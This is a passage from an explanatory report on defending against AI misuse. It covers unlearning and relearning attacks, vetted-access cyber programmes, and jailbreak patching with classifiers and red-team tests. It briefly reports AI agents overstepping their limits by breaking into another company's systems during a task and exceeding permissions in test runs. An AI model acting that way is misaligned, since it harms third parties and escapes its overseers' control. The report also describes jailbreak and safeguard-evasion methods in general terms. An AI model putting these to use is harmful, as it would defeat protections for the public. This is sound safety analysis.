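| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Token filtering: 13 times that of RMU. Document filtering: 1.5 times | Slightly weaker biology |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Reserved part: 7 times that of RMU. Document filtering: 6.5 to 7 times | Reserved part: other subjects learned 6 per cent more slowly |

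The advantage of filtering whole documents ranges from 1.5 times to more than ten times, partly because the studies measured different things. Rathi and Radford measured how much text a model needed in retraining to predict medical writing as well as an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to factual questions and compared filtering with a different defence. Filtering's advantage also grew with model size in Rathi and Radford's study. Larger models needed less retraining to catch up, relative to the computing used in their original training, under both filtering and RMU, but the decline was steeper for RMU.

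Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offered an explanation of why unlearning wears off so easily. A model's representations vary a great deal in a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly in many others. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the representations in those few directions, and retraining changes them back. For any direction k, their analysis gives the share of the change that retraining reverses as roughly:

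Share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−b·σₖ²·T)

Here σₖ² is the amount of variation in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and b is a constant. If retraining has reversed 95 per cent of the change in one direction, it will have reversed only 3 per cent in a direction with a hundredth of the variation.

Xiao and colleagues therefore aimed unlearning at the directions with little variation. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, using the cybersecurity questions from Li and colleagues' test. The original model scored 57.6 per cent, and guessing would score about 25. RMU lowered the score to 28.7, but retraining brought it back to 54.6. The best combination of methods lowered it to 25.9, and retraining raised it only to 31.6. This combination also preserved more general knowledge than RMU did. The score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, fell from 65.1 to 64.7, whereas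 RMU had cut it to 52.8.

The new technique accounts for only part of the improvement. Added to RMU alone, it lowered the score after retraining by less than a point. The best combination also included two earlier techniques, which by themselves had held the score to 37.2. Other recent papers report similar progress. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model answered 36 per cent of the biology questions correctly after a little retraining, compared with 63 per cent with a standard unlearning method. In *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026), an addition to existing methods reduced how much of the removed capability a smaller model regained.

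These results come from the inventors of the methods, and a broader test in November 2026 was less encouraging. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) used a range of methods to try to remove harmless capabilities, such as knowledge of geography and the programming language Perl, from models of 67 million to 8 billion parameters. No method removed the target, withstood retraining and spared related skills all at once. In one set of five attempts to remove Perl, three damaged the model's ability in Bash, another programming language, before its ability in Perl had fallen to the intended level. Proud and Fram concluded that unlearning applied to a finished model is not yet enough on its own to show that an open-weight release is safe.

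### Never learned, or only suppressed?

Xiao and colleagues' test helps to distinguish missing knowledge from hidden knowledge. They divided the facts into two groups with as little overlap as possible, unlearned both, retrained the model on one group and tested it on the other. When the unlearning method was RMU, the model regained nearly its original score on the group it had not been retrained on, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the model.

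If a model is compared to Hendrycks and Mazeika's chemical plant, filtering is like never bringing the dangerous chemical onto the site, and RMU is like leaving it there in a sealed drum. The reserved-part method is like bringing the chemical in and later taking it away. This method resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, which suggests that a model can thoroughly lose something it has learned if the developer plans for the removal from the start.

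A model that was never trained on the data behind a capability may still learn that capability quickly, because the rest of its training can matter as much as what its developer left out. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a developer excludes a dataset completely and the model still gains the missing ability in a single training step. Similarly, a fluent Spanish speaker who has never studied Portuguese will learn it much faster than someone who speaks only Japanese.

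It is therefore more useful to ask what restoring a skill would cost than whether the model ever had it. Proud and Fram build cost into their definition of a successful removal. In simplified form, it has two conditions:

Highest dangerous score that an attacker with budget B can reach ≤ τ

Loss of useful skills ≤ ε

The developer chooses the limits τ and ε. No method can meet the first condition for every budget, since an attacker with enough compute could train a new model from scratch. A claim to have "removed" a capability is therefore incomplete unless the developer specifies which attackers it covers.

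By this standard, filtering is closer to hazard reduction than unlearning is, because it has kept knowledge out of reach through far more retraining. On an open-weight model, unlearning that a few hundred training steps can reverse is more like a patch. It stops people who only type questions but does little against those who can retrain the model, much as a door barrier stops half a metre of floodwater but not two metres.

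The same unlearning can count as removal when a company keeps the model's weights private. Users can then retrain the model only through a service the company controls, and *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* found that a provider could repeat the unlearning after each round of training with little compute. The removal can then last as long as the company keeps the weights secure.

### When the missing knowledge comes from elsewhere

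A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. A further defence, which scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, prevented this. No defence they tried withstood an attacker who could retrain the model as well as supply the text.

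How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the text, a person could use it without a model, so the model may add little. This argument is weaker when the hard part is choosing, understanding and combining sources. Human experts search the literature of their own field better than novices do. Casper and colleagues thought the same might be true of models but knew of no direct test on large ones. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be a worse research assistant than an unfiltered one.

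A capable model might also work out things that were never in its training data, or learn them from very little. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. They warn that filtering could become less effective in much larger models, which may learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from entirely harmless text.

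The experiments on filtering cannot settle this, because even the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* were far weaker than the leading models of their time and were not trained as chatbots. Casper and colleagues report that an attempt at filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, a stronger open-weight model from OpenAI. They suspect that success depends on how developers filter the data, but developers seldom publish how much they removed, so their results are hard to compare.

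### Knowledge that defenders also need

Filtering has worked best on whole fields of science or engineering. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, found less success with narrow scientific topics and with general tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works less well on tendencies because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to produce toxic language, whereas precise technical facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can find.

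Removing cybersecurity knowledge from a model would have both benefits and drawbacks, because an attacker looking for a flaw in a program and an engineer trying to repair it need much of the same knowledge. Li and colleagues warned that unlearning it could harm defenders as much as attackers, and suggested keeping the unaltered model for approved users. Casper and colleagues say it remains unclear whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also weakening defensive work. If it can't, removal might lower the hazard but raise society's vulnerability, because flaws in hospital or power-company software would go unrepaired for longer. The total risk could then rise or fall.

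The cybersecurity results from Xiao and colleagues are weak evidence that defenders keep the capabilities they need. General knowledge fell by less than half a point, but the exam ranges from law to virology, so it is a poor guide to whether a model can still repair code. The damage to Bash skills that Proud and Fram found is more relevant, although they tested programming in general rather than defensive work. A developer who wants to claim that defenders lose nothing would need to test the model on defensive tasks.

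### Is a temporary removal worth having?

Supporters of removal can reply that it doesn't have to be permanent to be useful. Monitoring and refusals offer little protection once a model has been downloaded or stolen. Preventing a model from learning a capability in the first place is one of the few safeguards that apply to every copy and are hard to undo.

The extra computing needed for retraining is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run several thousand, and Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suitable text may be harder to get. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on their benchmark, and O'Brien and colleagues argue that truly dangerous material could be much harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. This would hinder novices most, because gathering and checking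 the material takes the expertise they hoped to get from the model. Experts would find it easier, but they need the model's help less. O'Brien and colleagues caution that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into collecting such text relates to the text's effect on a model.

However, someone may only have to restore a removed capability once, because others can then use the restored copy. Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that some share models adapted for harmful uses. Suppose that 100 people want a model's help with an attack and only five of them could restore the missing capability. The other 95 can't get that help until one of the five publishes a restored copy.

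## How far can access controls reduce exposure?

Access control depends on the model's parameters never leaving the developer's computers, which prevents anyone from publishing a restored copy. The developer runs the model and decides who may send it requests, which requests to answer and how much of each answer a user sees. This lowers exposure only on the model-level reading, so the public benefits only if attacks become rarer or weaker.

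### From a public interface to no release

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the approach its name. The developer controls how people interact with an AI system instead of releasing it outright, so that they can use its safe capabilities but not its dangerous ones. This requires restricting what people do with the system and preventing them from getting around the restrictions by modifying it or working out its design. Shevlane argued that this works best when the system runs in the cloud rather than on the user's hardware.

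The loosest form of access control is an interface that anyone can use after opening an account. The developer can still refuse requests, keep records and close accounts, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model. An identity check ties the account to a real person or a registered company. In a vetted-user programme, applicants must also explain what they do and why their work needs a restricted capability. In a staged release, the developer admits one group after another. The tightest control is to withhold the model from everyone outside the company.

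Vetted-user programmes exist for both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025), the safety report released with the model, described a biology programme that offered a less restricted model to approved customers in fields such as biodefence.

Developers often move from one form of access control to another. In April 2026 Anthropic said it had no plans to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It instead gave access to Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other launch partners, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June it announced that it was adding about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). General release would need very strong safeguards, which, as far as Anthropic knew, no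 developer had yet built.

Withholding turned out to be the first stage of a release. By late August the public could use Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with a block on "dual-use" cyber work, which could help attackers as well as defenders.

OpenAI and Google have also given defenders access to new models first. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI released its newest cybersecurity model to a few approved customers in November and promised it to the rest of their access tier within weeks. Google had given vetted defenders first access to Gemini 4 Argon in September.

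Developers can also control what output users receive. Anthropic reasoned in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can prompt a model directly. Its Claude Security tool therefore runs Mythos 5 in the background, scans the customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask for an attack. The list would still be useful to an attacker, so the arrangement relies on customers scanning only code they own.

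### Two programmes for cybersecurity

Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Security professionals can apply to have some of those blocks lifted through a programme that has had three tiers since October 2026. Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the terms.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
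|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, to test them | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

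An individual needs government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. A security-testing firm that wants Red Team Access can offer a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a published flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are forbidden in every tier.

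OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. By April it was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In August the company divided access into two tiers, described in its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the outer layer of filters that screens cyber requests. Daybreak Red adds models specially trained to find flaws and write exploits. Both individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and requires legal statements about the work. Since September it has also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key.

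Both programmes have uncovered many flaws for defenders to fix. Anthropic's first 50 or so Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 rated high or critical in severity. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 in the core of one popular operating system, and an early campaign with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious ones in the Firefox browser. These figures show that approved users can do valuable work, but they don't measure how many attackers the checks have turned away.

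### The capability stays in the model

Access controls leave a model's capability intact. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the restricted cyber model was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, and that OpenAI did not expect it to be much more skilled. In the paper's first example, a user asked for working attack code against a published flaw in web software. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused. The same model wrote the code for a user with trusted access but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the code and also ran it against a live target.

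OpenAI later measured how often its models completed requests for advanced attack techniques. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary users and 2 per cent for users with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent. Sol's rate stayed low with Blue access because its training to refuse still applied after OpenAI removed the outer filters.

The models differed much less in skill than in compliance with requests. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than the cyber model under the standard limits in a test of turning a Chrome browser flaw into a full attack, although the cyber model was ahead on some other tasks. The security lab Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to GPT-6 Astra, the general model behind it, except on long tasks with many steps.

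In the two-version arrangement that Shah and colleagues described, ordinary users get a model without the dangerous skill. OpenAI's arrangement instead depends on the general model's refusals, and someone who gets past them may obtain much of what is reserved for vetted users.

### Fewer attackers, or more cautious ones?

An access check should be measured by the uplift it prevents, meaning the extra damage that the model would have enabled. Counting the people it shuts out can overstate or understate its value. Suppose a model would enable each of 90 novices to do an extra $1 million of damage and each of 10 skilled groups to do an extra $20 million, or $290 million in total. An identity check that stops every novice but none of the groups removes 90 per cent of the attackers but only 31 per cent of the extra damage. If the groups could manage nearly as well without the model, so that it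 adds only $2 million to the damage each can do, the same check removes 82 per cent of the extra damage.

Checks may also deter misuse by people who pass them. A security tester who has shown the developer a passport, and knows that the developer records every request, has a strong reason not to use the model for theft. The record is a much weaker deterrent to a foreign intelligence service or a criminal using somebody else's account, because deterrence works only if the record identifies the right person and someone can punish that person.

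Record-keeping also has gaps. Anthropic requires programme members to let it retain their data to look for misuse, but organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without retention. OpenAI also lets eligible business customers opt out of retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, whereas the company's existing checks for these customers examine each interaction separately. OpenAI is previewing a system that would look for patterns without letting its staff read the content. Meanwhile, it makes these customers responsible for making sure their own users follow its rules.

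If an attacker splits a harmful job into harmless-looking questions and nobody keeps a record of the earlier ones, the misuse is harder to trace as well as to stop. An investigator may have a verified name but no evidence of what that person did.

### Thieves and approved users

None of these controls work against someone who steals the model's weights. Shah and colleagues recommend limiting the number of employees who can access the weights without anyone else's approval. To make this practical, staff would do their ordinary development work through interfaces that let them train and test a model without handling the weights directly, and the company could concentrate on securing those interfaces.

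Stealing an approved user's account is an easier way in, and such an account is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one because the model refuses fewer requests. Anthropic's rules are meant to reduce this risk. From 15 December 2026, even its lowest tier requires a login method that resists phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords) and no longer accepts long-lived access keys. Red Team applicants must also state that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. These are largely the applicants' own assurances, so the protection depends on each organisation's honesty and competence.

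An approved person can also turn to misuse. OpenAI says in *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of its application form, that it doesn't expect the extra checks to prevent all misuse, but expects them to reduce the risk substantially alongside its other safeguards.

The number of insiders grows quickly as a programme expands. Anthropic is moving Glasswing members into its Specialized Access tier. If the roughly 200 organisations it had announced by June each filled 25 places, 5,000 people would have the company's most permissive access. These people might be trustworthy on average, but a developer cannot know that they all are.

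Vetting users also doesn't prevent a model from causing harm they didn't intend. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while pursuing a task. OpenAI later built a test that gives an agent a difficult assignment and places it among tempting, easily compromised services that it has no permission to attack. According to Riley, GPT-5.6-Cyber exceeded its permissions in 5.51 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07 per cent without safety instructions and in none with them. Such an attack wouldn't count as misuse, because the user didn't intend it, but the victim would suffer the same damage.

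### How soon does the capability appear elsewhere?

A restriction on one company's model loses much of its value once people can download a similar one. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which come from Chinese companies, are still some months behind.

In June 2026, Anthropic forecast more specifically that models with Mythos Preview's cyber skills would become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. Counting from the April announcement, the head start would last about eight to 14 months. But the forecast includes closed models, and rivals that run these on their own computers can also restrict access. The restriction fails completely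 only when someone releases the weights of a comparable model or offers access to one without checks.

Ordinary use of a model can also get around access controls through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without access to its weights. Developers commonly do this with their own models, and it is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

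Sources disagree about how much of China's progress is due to distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters cited an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. Both accounts come from people with a side in the argument, and neither includes a way to calculate distillation's share.

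How much developers could gain from tighter access controls depends partly on how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. If distillation is the main cause, stricter identity checks and limits on heavy use could lengthen the lag considerably. If Chinese developers would have made most of the progress anyway, the same measures would inconvenience customers and add little to the lag.

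Blocking dangerous answers may not be enough to stop other companies from copying a model's cyber capability. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning. A company that distils those general skills from millions of harmless programming answers might therefore gain some of the cyber capability without ever asking for an exploit. Developers can hardly restrict ordinary programming help without giving up much of the reason for offering the model.

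### Who stays outside?

Each control also keeps out some people with good reasons for access. OpenAI says its standard filters can block legitimate defensive work, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still get refusals for work their tier allows. Independent researchers can join only the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, which doesn't cover penetration testing or exploit writing. A new testing firm may have to wait a year before it can show the required business registration.

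The loss can be large for people who do specialised work. A technology chief at SpecterOps, a security company with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said the model did in less than a day work that earlier models had failed to do in weeks. OpenAI published the remark in its own launch announcement, so it is hardly neutral evidence, but it suggests what a researcher without access might be missing.

Restrictions on sharing findings can also harm organisations without access. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had loosened the rules on what Glasswing members could tell outsiders. Lawmakers and others had argued that restricting the findings would disadvantage smaller organisations. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to the company that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

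Countries outside the programmes face a similar problem. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explained that the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could divert the capability or a government could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are reasonable precautions against misuse, but a hospital doesn't choose the legal system it operates under. If attackers later obtain a comparable model, hospitals in excluded countries will have had less chance to prepare.

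The programmes also reach organisations outside the United States. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a $1 billion commitment that includes subsidised access, training and technical help for essential services in the United States and abroad. Organisations outside the programmes also benefit when members repair widely used software. A fix to the Linux operating system can protect any water company that installs it, whatever its country, but it won't repair a control program that only that company uses.

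### What can a few months buy?

The case for a temporary restriction is that defenders can use the capability before attackers get it. Anthropic calls this a "window of time" in which to find and fix flaws. Suppose a model could find 1,000 serious flaws in a set of important programs, defenders repair 50 a month, and attackers get a similar model after eight months. At that point, 600 flaws would remain. If defenders repaired 100 a month, only 200 would remain, the same number as after a 16-month delay at the slower pace. If they repaired none, the delay would postpone the attacks without making them less damaging.

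A staged release can therefore lower society's vulnerability, which shutting out attackers cannot do on its own. While the restriction holds, it also lowers the hazard on the society-level reading, because attackers have less help. The repairs keep society less vulnerable even after the restriction has failed. Repaired flaws stay fixed, although the overall gain shrinks as programmers write new software with new flaws and as stronger models find old ones that Mythos Preview missed.

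The early results support part of this argument. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has already released fixes for many of the 81 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found. But in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, six months after the start of Glasswing, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, despite the many flaws its partners had found. Flaws had become easier to find than ever, but somebody still has to check each report, write a repair and install it on every affected machine. A hospital that installs updates once a year could run the old version for the whole of an eight-month head start.

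## What does patching a particular attack achieve?

When an AI model runs on its developer's computers, a patch to the model or one of the filters around it reaches every user at once, whereas a hospital has to install each software update itself. A jailbreak that worked in the morning may fail by the afternoon. How much this speed helps depends on what attackers do before the patch arrives and what else they can try afterwards.

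### From a report to a fix

A patching cycle starts when somebody finds a way round the safeguards, such as a red team (people who attack a system so that its developer can repair it), an outsider hoping for a reward, or staff who monitor the model's use. The developer reproduces the attack, gathers or generates similar examples, retrains a filter or the model on them, and deploys the result. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes reproducing, mitigating and retesting each reported jailbreak. It also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time, equal to about 80 chips running for a year, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most harmful requests in a subject.

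Reward programmes pay outsiders to report weaknesses instead of using or selling them. Anthropic has offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* relies on timely repair. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them, and retrains its filters every 24 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has worked with the country's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting security researchers' methods of disclosing software flaws for use with AI safeguards.

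A patch can be very narrow. In 2026 a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 prompted US export controls. By 1 July the model was back with a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 2026). That figure does not measure how the filter performs against other techniques. A defence against a whole class of attacks would recognise the dangerous subject however an attacker disguised the request.

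### Learning from one example

Some patches fall in between, because a filter trained on one attack may also stop similar attacks. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how far this protection extends. Attackers had broken several promising defences within hours of their release, so the paper proposed that developers get better at repairing defences quickly instead of looking for a perfect one.

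One study tested defenses against six known attack methods on three models, giving the defender as few as one successful example of each method. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per method, keeping the approach but changing the harmful request. Of the five ways of using this material that the study compared, the best was to retrain the input filter, which checks each request before the main model answers it.

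After seeing one example of each attack method, the retrained filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6 per cent, and of variants it had not seen by 93.6 per cent. It refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. When the filter trained without the imitations, 12 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3 per cent when it trained on all 1,000. A filter that used less computing power and looked for telltale patterns of characters also did well against the original attacks, but its performance fell much more against the variants.

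These variants were all modifications of the six methods the defender had already seen, so the experiment doesn't show that a filter can learn from six methods to stop a seventh. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognise a harmful answer after sending it, for instance through slower human checks. They added that attackers who know how a developer makes its repairs might design attacks with that procedure in mind.

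### Filters for a whole subject

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to cover a class of requests from the start. They began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what a model may discuss. The rules allow explaining the properties of household chemicals, for example, but not helping someone purify restricted ones. A language model wrote examples of both kinds, and the team varied them through translation, rewording and known jailbreak techniques. They then trained one filter for requests and another for answers on these examples. The answer filter rescores the reply at every token, so it can stop a reply halfway through. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules and generates fresh examples.

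The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype by getting it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of them got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged it. This fault was a vulnerability in the security engineer's sense, and an engineer could simply repair it.

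The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in ordinary traffic and 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. In automated tests it refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, not this later version.

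A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported two gaps in the design. Some attackers scattered a harmful request among harmless text. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. The team responded with a single filter that judges each answer together with its question. The filter also blocked attacks other than those that had prompted it, so a series of patches can lead to a broader defence.

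Reading everything twice takes a lot of compute, so later versions ran a lighter check first and sent only suspicious exchanges to a larger filter. In the final version, the first check is a simple calculation on internal representations that the model already produces, and it sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger filter.

| Design | Testers' attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Computing cost of the filters (older design = 100) | Requests refused in ordinary use |
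|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Internal check, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here means an attack that gets a model to give at least six of eight forbidden answers in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found only one such weakness in the final version in about 1,736 hours of trying.

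These counts are small, so the difference could be due to chance. At the older design's rate, testers would have found three or four weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, with a roughly 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The evidence for judging question and answer together is stronger. Testers found eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts on the three designs that do this, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. However, the team changed the questions and rewards along the way, so the tests were not identical.

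Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak also depends on who does the testing. No participant in the reward programme found one for the version with both a small filter and a larger one, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent means 500 refusals in a million requests, but some users get far more of them than others. A filter for biological weapons will interrupt biologists far more often than accountants. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026 because they were stopping too much legitimate work, but kept the blocks on virology and toxicology. A patch that recognises one attack method avoids most of these interruptions, since few biologists phrase their questions like a jailbreak.

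### How long does it take to get through?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares how long an expert needed to defeat the safeguards on two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a published jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. On the later one, an expert needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to invent a new method. The institute had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

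Progress was uneven. Biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects, and the institute often found it much easier to get a model to help with other kinds of harm. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up still worked on some recent models. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and in one set of tests capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The institute attributed the differences mostly to how much effort companies had put into their defences.

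In 2026 the same team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but that the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. A developer can say it has deployed a fix, but without a second test outsiders don't know how long the next jailbreak would take.

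FAR.AI, a research non-profit, has measured the effort in money. It broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding one cost $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyber requests alone. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next lowest, at $278. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

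*Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that in June a security researcher got past the model's filters in less than 48 hours. Both this and FAR.AI's result can be right, because Anthropic had added at least one new filter by the time FAR.AI published in late July, and because FAR.AI's tools combined common techniques, whereas a skilled person can invent new ones. Neither result shows how much of the improvement came from patching.

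### What makes a patch worth having?

A patch's worth depends on how soon the developer discovers the attack, how long the repair takes, how much harm attackers can do in the meantime, and how many variants the fix also stops. The amount of misuse that still happens is roughly:

Misuse despite the patch = r × (D + F) + r × s × L

Here r is the number of successful misuses a day, D is the number of days before the developer learns of the attack, and F is the number of days the fix takes. After the fix, a share s of the misuse continues through variants of the attack, and attackers would keep trying for L more days.

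In an invented example, attackers succeed ten times a day, the developer notices after 20 days and the fix takes another day. The fix lets through 6 per cent of the misuse, and attackers keep trying for another 300 days. That makes 210 misuses before the fix and 180 after it, compared with 3,210 if the developer does nothing. Shortening the repair from a day to an hour would prevent fewer than ten misuses. Noticing the attack after five days would prevent 150, and a fix that let through only 0.4 per cent would prevent 168. A developer that already retrains its filters every day would therefore gain more from better monitoring and broader fixes than from faster repairs.

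Monitoring is harder to improve than repair, because the developer doesn't control when an attack is discovered. Developers can find a jailbreak on a public forum within hours, but a group that keeps its method private and uses it rarely may go unnoticed for months. An attack that gets past the filter may also get past the monitor that should report it. Peng and colleagues expect monitoring to allow a timely response especially if most people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm and use methods similar to those of malicious users.

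The formula also treats every misuse as equally harmful. If an attacker needs only one answer to do enormous damage, a patch the next day comes too late. Peng and colleagues therefore consider quick repair better suited to harms that build up over many small failures or require long use of a jailbroken model. Building a weapon may fit the second description. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice would need reliable, detailed answers at many stages, so a patch could cut off the help partway through. But a novice who knows which questions to ask can collect the answers in an evening and save them, in which case the patch helps only if new problems come up later in the laboratory.

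### Copies that no patch can reach

Patches work on a hosted model because every request passes through the developer's system, but the developer cannot patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a corrected version, but an attacker has no reason to install it and can remove the filters and refusals from the old one. In its tests, the UK AI Security Institute broke the safeguards on open-weight models about as quickly as those on the less well-defended hosted models.

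A corrected version can still help when a company offers an open-weight model to its customers through a website. The company can install the new version or a better filter, which will stop people who try to misuse that website. Neither change will stop anyone who runs the old version on their own machine, so the time to repair is effectively infinite for those users.

### How much vulnerability is left?

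On the model-level reading, vulnerability is how easily attempts at misuse succeed, so a patch lowers it only if fewer attempts succeed afterwards. Suppose an attacker knows three jailbreaks that take 10 minutes, 12 minutes and seven hours to apply. Fixing the quickest adds two minutes to the attacker's work. Fixing the 12-minute one as well raises the time to seven hours. Fixing only the seven-hour one changes nothing for this attacker, although in all three cases the developer can report another weakness repaired.

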